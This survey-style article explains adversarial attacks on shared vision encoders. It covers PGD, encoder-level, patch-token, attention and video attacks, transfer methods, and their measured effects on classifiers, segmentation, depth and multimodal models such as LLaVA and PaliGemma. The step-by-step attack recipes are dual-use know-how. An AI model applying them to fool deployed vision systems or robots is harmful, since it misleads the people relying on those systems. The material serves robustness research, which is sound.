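# Adversarial vulnerability of strong vision encoders and the search for a defence that works across tasks

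## What is a vision encoder, and what does it mean to attack one?

A vision encoder is a neural network that converts an image into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which other programs use in place of the pixels. Its developers train it once, on hundreds of millions or billions of images, and the same network can then help to classify photographs, estimate distances, find matching pictures, steer a robot or interpret images for a chatbot. An adversarial example is an image to which someone has deliberately made a small change, so that a network makes a mistake on it while a person sees no relevant difference. Researchers first described neural networks' weakness to such images in 2013, and encoders still have it, although they have become far more capable since then.

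### How an encoder and its heads divide the work

Most current encoders are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into a grid of square patches and turns each patch into a vector, or list of numbers. It adds one more vector, the class token, which gathers information from the whole image. A stack of layers then updates every vector using the others, and outputs one patch token per patch plus the class token. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, describe a small model that cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches and so produces 197 tokens of 384 numbers each.

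A task head turns the encoder's numbers into an answer. It is a much smaller network that engineers train on labelled examples of one task. If *f* is the encoder and *g* is the head, the answer for an image *x* is *g*(*f*(*x*)). A company with five tasks needs one encoder and five heads.

In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) show how small *g* can be. To classify an image, they train a single linear layer, which computes one weighted sum per class. To segment an image (label every pixel with the kind of thing it belongs to), they apply such a layer to each patch token. This gives a coarse map of perhaps 32 × 32 cells, which they enlarge to 512 × 512 pixels. To estimate depth, they attach the class token to every patch token and use a linear layer to sort each location into one of 256 distance bins. Retrieval needs no head, because the system ranks database images by the cosine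 of the angle between their embeddings and the query's embedding.

Engineers usually keep the encoder frozen, meaning that they leave its weights unchanged while they train the heads. This sacrifices little accuracy. When Oquab and colleagues retrained their largest encoder for the ImageNet classification benchmark, accuracy rose only from 86.5% to 88.5%, and the retraining required a long run and a separate copy of the encoder for that one task. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors*, a 2026 study of image forensics, is one exception. It adapts the encoder, either through a small set of added weights or by full retraining, before a light head marks the manipulated pixels.

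### The main families

The DINO family learns from images without labels or captions. Caron and colleagues trained two copies of a network, a "student" and a "teacher". The student receives large and small crops of an image, the teacher receives only the large ones, and training pulls the student's output towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. DINOv2 added a second task, in which the student must reproduce the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student, and used 142 million curated images. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) scaled up to 6.7 billion parameters and a curated core of 1,689 million images, selected from about 17 billion Instagram pictures. At that scale, long training made the patch tokens worse even as classification improved. To counter this, DINOv3 keeps the similarities among an image's patches close to those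 in an earlier version of the model.

CLIP and SigLIP learn from images paired with text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) built CLIP by training an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million such pairs that they had collected. A batch of *N* pairs gives *N*² combinations of image and text, which is over a billion for their batches of 32,768. Training raises the cosine similarity of the *N* true pairs and lowers it for the rest. CLIP can then classify images without any labelled examples. A user embeds the names of the candidate classes as text and picks the one whose embedding is nearest to the image's.

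*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) introduced SigLIP, which replaces CLIP's comparison across the batch with a separate yes-or-no decision about whether each combination of image and text belongs together. According to *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), this means large batches need fewer computing resources. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) partly merges the two traditions. It adds captioning to the training and, for the last fifth, the student-teacher and hidden-patch exercises of the DINO line. The released models range from 86 million to 1 billion parameters.

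Newer encoders are also available. *Clipstral* (Csákány, 2026) presents a 1.2-billion-parameter encoder for images, video and multilingual text, and Meta distributes the 30-billion-parameter MetaEncoder.

### Why one encoder ends up in many products

The most obvious reason to use a frozen encoder is to save computation. As Siméoni and colleagues point out, one pass of an image through it can feed several tasks, which matters most on small devices. Another reason is that it can perform well. Their frozen model, with a suitable head on top, matched or beat specialised systems at detection and segmentation. The face study mentioned above tests whether frozen encoders can tell a live face from a printed or replayed one. In robotics, *CIALLO* (2026) passes the current and future frames from every camera through the same frozen DINOv2.

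Multimodal models, language models that receive images through a vision encoder, mostly use encoders from the text-trained family. *RADIO1D* (2026) reports that PaliGemma, Idefics2, Cambrian-1, NVILA and Qwen3-VL use the SigLIP line, and finds DINOv3 stronger on tasks that need detail at each location but weaker at reading text in images. *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* (2026) cites evidence that the encoder determines how well a multimodal model perceives when the language model is held fixed.

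Encoders are also reused from product to product without anyone reconsidering the choice. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026) examined three families of robot models and found that the released versions inherit their encoder from the multimodal model beneath them, with no published test of alternatives. One of them, π0.5, builds on PaliGemma, which *Dithering Defense* (2026) describes as a frozen SigLIP encoder joined to the language model Gemma. So a network that learned to match pictures with captions now helps to move a robot. This reuse matters for security because most of these encoders are public, and an attacker can download the same file as the engineer.

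### The first adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier output a label they chose, while keeping every pixel value within the valid range. They altered photographs of different subjects so that AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled them all "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

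Whether a change fools the classifier depends far more on its direction than on its size, and random noise almost never points in a harmful direction. In their experiment on handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the network still got 51% of them right. Computed changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

The same paper describes what looks in hindsight like the first attack on a system with a frozen encoder. Other researchers had trained the encoder, a network of about a billion parameters, without labels on some 10 million YouTube images. The paper adds a simple car detector on top of the encoder's last layer, without retraining the encoder, and finds small changes to images that make the detector miss cars it had recognised before. It also finds that adversarial examples for one network can mislead others,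 including some trained on entirely separate data.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a faster attack than the slow optimisation that Szegedy and colleagues had run for each image. It computes the gradient once per image (how much the network's error would grow if each pixel became slightly brighter), then shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the error. An ordinary image file discards any difference finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to changes of about that size. In the paper's example, a change equivalent to the smallest bit of such a file altered GoogLeNet's classification. On handwritten digits, with a much larger ε of 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

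### What the attacker computes

Later work mostly turned the original question around. The attacker no longer seeks the smallest change that causes an error, but fixes a perturbation budget and seeks the worst error within it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(g(f(x+\delta)),\, y\big)$$

Here δ is the change to the image, *y* the right answer and *L* the loss, a number that grows as the head's answer gets worse. The condition under the "max" means that no pixel value can change by more than ε. A common choice is ε = 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. This formula describes a task-specific attack because it includes the head *g*. An encoder-level attack leaves out the head and pushes *f*(*x* + δ) away from *f*(*x*).

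The standard way to search for a solution is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the reference attack. It repeats the step of Goodfellow and colleagues with a smaller stride α:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big)$$

The symbol ∇ₓ*L* is the gradient of the loss at the current image. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction for each pixel, up or down. The projection Π moves any pixel outside the permitted range back to the edge of that range.

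Take an invented grey image of four pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 levels and a stride of 2.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original brightness | 100 | 180 | 60 | 251 |
| Gradient of the loss | +0.5 | −1.2 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| After one step | 102 | 178 | 58 | 253 |
| Permitted range | 92–108 | 172–188 | 52–68 | 243–255 |

Pixels 1 and 4 become brighter and pixels 2 and 3 become darker, because these changes raise the loss. Pixel 3 moves as far as pixel 2, although its gradient is much smaller, because the step uses only the gradient's sign. The loss rises by roughly 2 × (0.5 + 1.2 + 0.1 + 0.8) = 5.2. All four values are still within their ranges, so the projection changes nothing yet. If the signs stayed the same, a fifth step would take pixel 1 to 110 and the projection would return it to 108. Pixel 4 would stop earlier, at 255, the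 maximum pixel value. With a real network, the attacker recomputes the gradient after every step because it changes with the image.

An attacker can do little with four pixels, but a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that for a linear model, changing each value by at most ε can have a total effect that grows in proportion to the number of values, so many changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output.

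PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change. To test its reliability, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so the researchers conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. Their evidence comes from two datasets of very small images, so it supports using PGD as a first test more strongly than it supports trusting a defence that passes.

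The settings vary between studies. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, run 50 steps with ε = 8/255, then save each altered image as an ordinary file and reload it before measuring the effect. Saving rounds each value to a whole brightness level, which can weaken an attack that relies on fractional values. They also aim for an average distortion equivalent to about 2.5 brightness levels per value, well below the maximum of 8.

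### What the attacker knows and may change

The gradient in the PGD formula depends on the model's weights. An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient directly, which is called a white-box attack. An attacker without them can use a query attack, submitting many altered images to the target and using its answers to adjust the next one. Alternatively, the attacker can use a transfer attack, computing the change on a different model, called the surrogate, and hoping that it also works on the target. A query attack needs access to the running system and leaves a trail of odd requests, whereas a transfer attack may need only one submission.

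Papers define "grey-box" differently. In *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge of the target, such as its architecture but not its weights. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) uses the term for an attacker who doesn't know the architecture and trains a surrogate. Shared encoders make the term even less clear, because an attacker may have all of the encoder's weights but know nothing about the head. It is safer to state what the attacker has access to than to rely on a label like "grey-box".

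An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer, such as "ostrich".

The attacks described so far change every pixel slightly. An adversarial patch changes only a small area, but it can change the pixels there by any amount, and anyone can see it. Gupta and Passerone describe printed patches and stickers as among the most common physical attacks, and Guo and colleagues add spectacle frames that fool face recognition. These objects must keep working under different lighting and camera angles, while a pixel-bounded attack on a digital file does not have to. A defence against one kind of attack may not help against the other, because each allows the attacker different changes.

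### How to measure the damage

Clean performance is how well a system does on unaltered images. Robust accuracy is the share of images it still gets right after an attack within a stated budget. Accuracy works for classification and for answering questions about images, but other tasks need other measures. The right-hand column below shows the clean results that Oquab and colleagues got from their largest DINOv2 model, with the model frozen and a linear head added where the task needs one.

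| Task | Measure | Clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Accuracy: share of images with the right label | 86.5% (ImageNet) |
| Segmentation | mIoU: overlap of predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes | 49.0 (ADE20k) |
| Depth estimation | RMSE: root of the mean squared depth error; lower is better | 0.344 (NYU Depth) |
| Retrieval | mAP: how consistently the right pictures rank first, averaged over queries | 73.6 (Oxford buildings, medium) |
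| Captioning | CIDEr: agreement with captions written by people, with more weight on informative phrases | none |

A successful attack lowers four of these and raises the RMSE. The metrics have different scales, so a ten-point loss of mIoU can't be compared with a ten-point loss of accuracy. A fair account of a defence therefore gives each task's result under attack beside its clean result.

Measured robust accuracy also depends on the attack used. If PGD with 50 steps leaves 40% of the images correctly classified, the true robust accuracy for that budget is at most 40%, because the other 60% are already known to fail and a better attack could break more. Published figures are therefore upper limits, and a weak attack can make a vulnerable system look robust.

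Pulfer and colleagues use "robust" only for resistance to accidental degradation, such as blur or compression, and "security" for resistance to an adversary. In their tests, a system built on DINOv2 held up well against accidental degradation but failed against adversarial attacks. The DINOv2 paper has the phrase "robust visual features" in its title, but the paper's robustness tests used unusual photographs, sketches and corrupted images, none of them computed to defeat the model.

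## How can one altered image break many tasks at once?

When one encoder feeds five heads, all five use the same embedding. An attacker who corrupts that embedding doesn't need to know what any of the heads does.

Attacks on a network's internal activations predate today's encoders. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Sabour and colleagues altered images so that these activations resembled those for a picture of something else, without using the network's output. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) applied similar reasoning to encoders trained without labels, and damaged both classification and retrieval. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues extended the tests to segmentation and depth estimation in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024). Pulfer and colleagues then measured what an attacker gains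 and loses by ignoring the task-specific head.

### The attack step by step

The attacker in Pulfer and colleagues' procedure needs the encoder's weights, the image to alter and a collection of ordinary images.

1. Compute the embeddings of the ordinary images and average them. Call the average μ.
2. Compute the embedding of the clean image and subtract μ. This result stays fixed as the reference.
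3. Compute the embedding of the current version of the image, subtract μ, and take the cosine similarity to the reference.
4. Use the gradient to shift the pixels so that the similarity falls.
5. Project the image back into the budget and repeat from step 3.

After 50 rounds the attacker saves the image. In one line, the search is for

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \cos\big(f(x+\delta)-\mu,\; f(x)-\mu\big)$$

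A cosine of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

Subtracting the average embedding, μ, matters because some encoders give all images' embeddings a large common component. Suppose μ is (10, 0), the clean image's embedding is (10, 1) and the attacked image's is (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, so the attack seems to have had almost no effect. Subtracting μ turns the embeddings into (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose similarity is −1. In practice the gain was modest. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, subtracting μ lowered accuracy after the attack from 9.2% to 6.2% for the encoder MAE, and from 0.4% to 0.2% for DINOv2.

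The similarity is at its maximum at the clean image, so the exact gradient there is zero and gives no direction to follow. Kowalczuk and colleagues avoid this by starting from the image plus random noise within the budget. They also maximise the straight-line distance between the embeddings instead of minimising their cosine similarity.

### Class token or patch tokens?

The attacker can shift the class token, the patch tokens or both. Pulfer and colleagues tried all three options on ViT-S, the smallest DINOv2 model, with heads trained on Pascal VOC photographs. For comparison, they ran a task-specific attack on each head at the same level of distortion.

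| Attack | Classification accuracy (%) | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Encoder-level, class token | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Encoder-level, patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| Encoder-level, both | 2.0 | 13.3 |
| Task-specific, classification | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Task-specific, segmentation | 40.6 | 9.2 |

The patch-token attack ruins both tasks without using either head. The segmentation attack harms segmentation slightly more, but the classifier still labels 40.6% of the resulting images correctly.

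Task-specific attacks can also damage other tasks. The attack on classification cut segmentation to 19.8 mIoU, about as far as the class-token attack did. In the example images, the outlines in the segmentation map mostly survive but the labels inside them change, for example from bus to train. This may explain the drop, because mIoU counts mislabelled pixels as errors even when the object's outline is correct.

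Surprisingly, attacking the class token hurts classification less than attacking the patch tokens. In a separate run, the class-token attack lowered the class token's cosine similarity with its clean value to −0.8 and left 7.5% of images correctly classified. The patch-token attack lowered that similarity only to −0.3 but left just 0.1% of images correctly classified. Distance from the clean embedding is therefore only a proxy for damage to a task.

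Attacks on the last of the model's 12 layers worked best, which makes sense because the heads read that layer. But the damage didn't grow steadily with depth. Accuracy was 27.1% when the attack pushed the class token at layer 3 and 91.1% when it did so at layer 6. Pulfer and colleagues don't explain why.

### Relative efficiency

To compare an encoder-level attack with the best that an attacker with the head could do, Pulfer and colleagues define relative efficiency:

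$$\eta = 100 \times \frac{\text{result under encoder-level attack} - \text{clean result}}{\text{result under task-specific attack} - \text{clean result}}$$

A value of 0% means an attack has no effect, and 100% means it does as much damage as the task-specific attack. The class-token attack lowers the segmentation score from 81.4 to 19.2, a loss of 62.2, while the segmentation attack lowers it to 9.2, a loss of 72.2. The class-token attack therefore scores 86% (62.2 / 72.2). The patch-token attack scores 97%.

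One weakness of the measure is that it treats the task-specific attack as the best possible one, which it may not be. On the next larger DINOv2 model, the patch-token attack scored 102% on segmentation, so the attack that used the head had failed to find a more damaging image within the same limits.

Relative efficiency can overstate the strength of the encoder-level attack on tasks where the score has a floor. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so two attacks that both reach zero look equally strong even if one is much stronger. Depth error has no such limit. In tests by Kowalczuk and colleagues, the small DINOv2 model's depth error rose from 0.49 to 1.54 under the encoder-level attack and to 2.60 under the task-specific one. The first increase is 50% of the second, which gives a relative efficiency of 50%. For the next larger model, the figure is 36%. The encoder-level attack still tripled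 the small model's error, so the depth map is badly wrong under either attack. But the near-100% figures for classification don't mean that knowing the task head is useless to an attacker.

Retrieval needs no task head, so an attack on the embedding is also an attack on the task. Such an attack cut the small DINOv2 model's score on easy queries from 82.1 to 0.6.

### Encoders joined to language

CLIP also has no trained head for an attacker to study when it classifies images from class names alone (zero-shot classification). Pulfer and colleagues attacked only its image encoder, and accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer set of test images for the ImageNet classes, fell from 55.95% to 0.03%. The right class was among the model's top five predictions for 0.21% of images, down from 83.39%.

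They then attacked PaliGemma through its SigLIP encoder, without running the much larger language model. The attack damaged captions most, cutting the CIDEr score from 131.4 to 16.4. In one case, the model described dogs sniffing around a fire hydrant as a cat eating a dead mouse. Roughly halving the distortion, to about 1.4 brightness levels per value, still cut the score to 33.0.

Question answering held up better. Accuracy fell from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes-or-no questions and from 76.9% to 41.6% on open-ended "other" questions. Guessing explains part of the difference between the two types, since a language model without useful image information can still get about half of the yes-or-no questions right.

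These figures probably understate the problem. *Dithering Defense*, from the same research group, repeats the PaliGemma attack with a budget of 3/255 and compares plain PGD with SIA, which averages the gradient over randomly resized, flipped and rotated copies of the image. Accuracy on the "other" questions was 51.8% under PGD and 32.7% under SIA.

### VEAttack

In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain why an attack on the encoder reaches the language model. In a multimodal model such as LLaVA, a small connector translates patch tokens into the language model's format. If the connector is a linear layer with weight matrix *W*, a change of size Δ in the patch tokens changes the connector's output by at least σ_min(*W*) × Δ. Here σ_min(*W*) is the matrix's smallest singular value, the smallest factor by which it can stretch any input. They measured a value of about 0.6 in LLaVA-1.5-7B,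 so at least about 60% of the disturbance reaches the language model. This guarantees that the language model receives a different input, but not that it gives a wrong answer.

The attack is close to the patch-token version above, using PGD to lower the cosine similarity between clean and attacked patch tokens. With a budget of 4/255, it cut the average CIDEr score of three multimodal models from 104.8 to 5.8. Average accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images, fell from 33.3% to 8.1%.

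Mei and colleagues also tested how well attacks made for one language task work on others. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The task-specific rows use APGD, a variant of PGD that sets its step size automatically and here has access to the whole model.

| Attack | COCO captions (CIDEr) | VQAv2 questions (%) | OK-VQA questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 74.5 | 58.9 |
| Aimed at captions | 13.1 | 45.9 | 25.7 |
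| Aimed at VQAv2 | 58.5 | 25.3 | 41.7 |
| Aimed at OK-VQA | 43.8 | 53.3 | 14.6 |
| VEAttack | 7.1 | 38.4 | 21.9 |

On both question sets, the attack aimed at that set does the most damage and VEAttack comes second. VEAttack's efficiency relative to those attacks is 73% on VQAv2 and 84% on OK-VQA. On captions it is 106%, but only because the comparison was with APGD, which was not the strongest attack available. A white-box method that combines several attacks lowered the caption score to 3.1. That method took 41.9 hours on the full caption test set, compared with 8.5 hours for VEAttack, which never has to run the language model.

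The two attacks also cause different kinds of errors. Captions altered by APGD tended to stay close to the original scene, keeping details such as the water or the running, while VEAttack's captions described unrelated objects. This fits how the attacks work, since APGD searches for the easiest way to make the words wrong, while VEAttack scrambles the visual information passed to the language model.

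*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) presents a targeted version of the same approach, which steers the encoder's embedding towards a chosen one, and reports strong results against several open multimodal models.

### Attacking attention

An attacker can also target the step that produces the embeddings. In every layer of a transformer, each token takes in information from all the tokens in proportion to a set of weights that add up to one. These weights form the attention matrix. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, change the image so that each patch's weights favour the wrong tokens.

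The attack's loss multiplies each clean attention weight by the corresponding attacked weight and sums the products over all patches in the last layer, excluding the class token. Suppose a patch originally gives three others the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Before the attack, the sum is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If the attack changes the weights to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the sum falls to 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.18. No weight can be negative, so the attacker can only lower the sum by taking attention away from the patches that originally received it.

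Silva and colleagues compared this loss with one that pushes the embedding away from its clean value, and with a combination of the two. The perturbation budget was 2/255 for classification and retrieval and 8/255 for the other tasks.

| Task | Measure | Embedding | Attention | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (ViT-B/16) | Attack success, % | 97.9 | 86.4 | 98.4 |
| Finding the caption for an image (CLIP, Flickr30K) | Right caption missing from top ten, % | 97.4 | 74.8 | 97.7 |
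| Captioning (BLIP-2; clean 129.1) | CIDEr | 19.4 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| Segmentation (DINOv2 ViT-B; clean 45.0) | mIoU | 4.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Depth (DINOv2 ViT-B; clean 0.46) | RMSE | 1.07 | 1.35 | 1.34 |

The embedding loss does more damage in the first two rows and the attention loss does more in the last three. The different budgets don't explain this, because the embedding loss also did slightly more damage to CLIP's zero-shot classification at 8/255. But the gaps are sometimes small on dense tasks, which need an answer for every location. On the smaller DINOv2 model, depth error rose to 1.44 with one loss and 1.50 with the other, both well below the 2.60 that the task-specific depth attack reached.

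### Why tasks respond to different targets

Silva and colleagues attribute the split to what each task needs. Classification and retrieval depend on a summary of the whole image, and the relations between patches matter little. Segmentation, depth estimation and captioning depend on where things are and how they relate, which attention between patches encodes.

An attack does the most damage when it corrupts the tokens that the next component reads. This more mechanical account explains more of the results. Dense heads and the language model in LLaVA both read patch tokens. When Mei and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B with a budget of 4/255, the caption score was 25.5 after they targeted the class token, 7.1 after they targeted the patch tokens, and 10.5 after they targeted both. Adding the class token made the attack less effective, presumably because it used part of the limited budget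 on a token that the language model doesn't read.

They also derive a bound on how much an attack on the class token disturbs the patch tokens. In one layer, the disturbance to the patch tokens is at most about 3/√*n* of the disturbance to the class token, where *n* is the number of patches. With 256 patches, that is 19%. The effect is diluted because each patch draws information from 257 tokens, only one of which is the class token. The derivation assumes that attention is spread almost evenly, which real attention often isn't, and that one weight matrix has a norm close to 1. They measured 1.23, which raises the bound to about 25%. The formula is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, and the caption scores are stronger evidence than the formula.

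Dilution also helps explain the odd result in the DINOv2 table, where the patch-token attack beat the class-token attack even at classification. The class token gathers information from the patches at each layer, so corrupting hundreds of patches corrupts what it gathers, whereas an attack on the class token barely affects the patches. Mei and colleagues found a similar pattern in CLIP. Across twelve classification datasets, the patch-token attack cut average accuracy from 58.8% to 7.3%, while the class-token attack cut it to 12.3%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the class-token attack used straight-line distance, which did much worse than cosine similarity in their other tests. An attack that also used the class names, and so was tailored to the task, cut accuracy to 1.3%.

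An attacker who doesn't know the task should target the patch tokens. Kowalczuk and colleagues instead targeted the class token for classification and the patch tokens for segmentation and depth, which requires knowing at least what type of task the victim performs.

Among language tasks, the harm from an altered image depends partly on the text prompt. Mei and colleagues found that LLaVA's output gave the image tokens slightly more attention when captioning than when answering questions (0.10 against 0.08 on average), and gave the user's instructions less (0.35 against 0.47). Altering the image should do less harm when the model relies more on the words of the question. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) adds that captioning often relies on information in individual patches, while question answering is more sensitive to the match between image regions and words. This suggests that an attack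 designed to break that match could harm question answering more than VEAttack does.

### Video encoders

In video, an attacker can also disrupt the continuity between frames. In *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025, published at AAAI 2026), Lu, Yu and colleagues attack open video encoders with a three-part loss. The first part pushes each frame's embedding away from its clean value. The second, a contrastive term, grows as an altered frame comes to resemble the clean versions of other frames more than its own. The third lowers the similarity between neighbouring altered frames, so that the video seems to jump.

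The attack also lowered scores on action detection, which means finding when an action starts and stops in a long video and naming it. With a budget of 8/255 and only four steps, it cut the scores of three detectors built on frozen encoders from about 50 to below 0.5. The score of a fourth detector, whose developers had fine-tuned the encoder, fell from 53.2 to 4.1.

Adding the contrastive part lowered the detectors' scores far more than adding the frame-to-frame part. Averaged over the four detectors, the score was 9.9 with the first part alone, 1.4 with the contrastive part added, and 9.1 with the frame-to-frame part added instead. Breaking the continuity between frames therefore contributed little, at least for this task.

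Of the 24 tasks the paper counts, 23 are categories of questions that multimodal models answer about short videos, such as the order of events or the direction of a movement. The damage was much more uneven across these categories. Across the 20 in MVBench, the attack turned an average of 42% of Video-LLaVA's correct answers into wrong ones. The rate was 79% for fine-grained actions and 20% for changes of state.

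## When does an attack built on one model work on another?

In a transfer attack, the attacker alters an image to fool one model, the surrogate, and then tries it on another, the target. Public encoders are convenient surrogates because the target may contain one of them or a closely related encoder. In published results, the effect on the target ranges from almost none to almost complete failure. The effect depends largely on whether the attacker has found a weakness that both models share or one peculiar to the surrogate.

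### Overfitting to the surrogate

Running PGD for longer can make an attack transfer worse. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested over a hundred transfer attacks under common settings, with 1,000 images and a budget of 16/255. Their usual surrogate was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters and is an older design than the vision transformer. One large gradient step made ResNet-50 misclassify 49.2% of the images and VGG-16, another convolutional network, 54.6%. Ten smaller steps raised ResNet-50's error rate to 99.6% but lowered VGG-16's to 36.5%, because the longer search had exploited details of ResNet-50 that VGG-16 doesn't have.

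Techniques for raising transfer make this kind of overfitting harder. Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running total of past ones:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_1}$$

The attacker moves each pixel according to the sign of *g*, and μ sets how much the older gradients count. If one pixel's scaled gradient is +0.6, −0.2, +0.6 and −0.2 over four steps, plain PGD moves the pixel up, down, up and down, so it ends where it began. With μ = 1, the running total is 0.6, 0.4, 1.0 and 0.8, and the pixel moves up every time. Momentum keeps the attack from following fluctuations in the surrogate's gradient. Some later methods also average the gradient over several points near the current image. This favours broad regions of high loss over narrow peaks, which may be elsewhere in another model.

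Random input transformations stop the attack from relying on the exact position and size of a pattern in the surrogate's input. The simplest version randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation. The structure-invariant attack (SIA) cuts the image into blocks and transforms each one differently, which varies the details of the scene but keeps its overall arrangement. SIA did more damage to PaliGemma than plain PGD did.

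An attacker with several surrogate models can average their predictions or losses, so that the change to the image doesn't depend on one model's peculiarities. The attacker can also target a surrogate's intermediate features instead of its output. This avoids fitting the change to the surrogate's last layers, which are specific to its task. The better versions of this method concentrate on features that matter for recognising the object.

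The table gives the share of images that each model misclassified in Wang and colleagues' tests. The surrogate is ResNet-50 in every row except the last, which uses ResNet-50 together with VGG-16 and two other convolutional networks.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT (vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 |
| Ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| Momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 |
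| Random resizing and padding | 98.7 | 71.0 | 27.5 |
| SIA | 99.4 | 94.3 | 50.0 |
| Weighted intermediate features (BFA) | 98.4 | 94.1 | 52.7 |
| Four surrogates | 99.4 | 100.0 | 32.2 |

The ensemble did less damage to the vision transformer than SIA did with a single surrogate. Its members are all convolutional networks, so the attack could still overfit to that architecture.

Targeted attacks transfer much less well, because the second model has to output the specific wrong label the attacker chose. One method that succeeded on every image against ResNet-50 produced the chosen label in only 0.9% of cases on the vision transformer.

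More elaborate attacks don't necessarily transfer better. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On Success and Simplicity*, studied attacks that alter both an image and its caption. When they added more complex losses borrowed from contrastive learning, the attack worked better on the surrogate but little or no better on other models. They then simplified the usual three-stage procedure, partly by dropping its last stage. On one retrieval benchmark, the simplified attack transferred 8% to 15% better than the best earlier method and took about a third of the time.

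### Which comparisons are fair?

New transfer methods can look better than they are if their developers don't compare them with strong older ones. Wang and colleagues give AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM as examples. Both came after variance tuning, which averages gradients around the current image, but they fooled the vision transformer on only 13.2% and 15.1% of the images, compared with 31.9% for variance tuning. Developers of several input transformations compared them with gradient methods such as momentum, which are often weaker, instead of with other transformations. An attacker can combine a transformation with a gradient method, so showing that one beats the other is weak evidence about which to include in the strongest attack.

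Test conditions can also distort the results. Several studies feed the target model fractional pixel values that an ordinary image file can't store. Others use old ResNet weights, although the current ones are more robust. Comparisons should also account for computation, because many recent methods calculate gradients for several copies of the image at every step. A method that uses twenty copies should at least beat a simpler attack given twenty times as many gradients.

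Wang and colleagues' averages overstate how well the attacks transfer because they include the surrogates, on which the attacks nearly always succeed. The plain four-model ensemble has an average success rate of 66.8% over all 13 models and defences, but only 52.2% without its four surrogates. Wang and colleagues also conclude that methods which adjust the surrogates' weights or gradients outperform equal averaging, but three of the four methods they cite score below the plain ensemble's 66.8%, and the fourth scores 67.1%.

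A high "success rate" can also include mistakes that the target makes without any attack. In the same benchmark, almost every attack scores at least 39% against a network trained on attacked images, including attacks that have little effect on other networks. Many of these successes are probably images that the network misclassifies anyway. The question-answering results in *Grounding-Driven Attack* show this problem more clearly. The paper lists a success rate of 64.2% for its attack against LLaVA, but the rate is already 51.2% on clean images.

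### The same encoder with a new head

If the target uses the surrogate's exact encoder, the attacker already has the weights that matter most. The encoder-level attacks in the previous section work in this setting. But an attack can still overfit to the surrogate's head.

Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, tested whether attacks transfer between SAN and DeOP, two segmentation systems built on CLIP's ViT-B encoder. An attack that maximised SAN's error cut SAN's score from 54.1 to 7.1 mIoU, but DeOP's only from 48.7 to 37.2. They then attacked CLIP alone, without using either system's head, by lowering the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked versions of every token in all 12 layers. This reduced DeOP to 5.7 and SAN to 6.1, slightly below its score under the attack designed for it.

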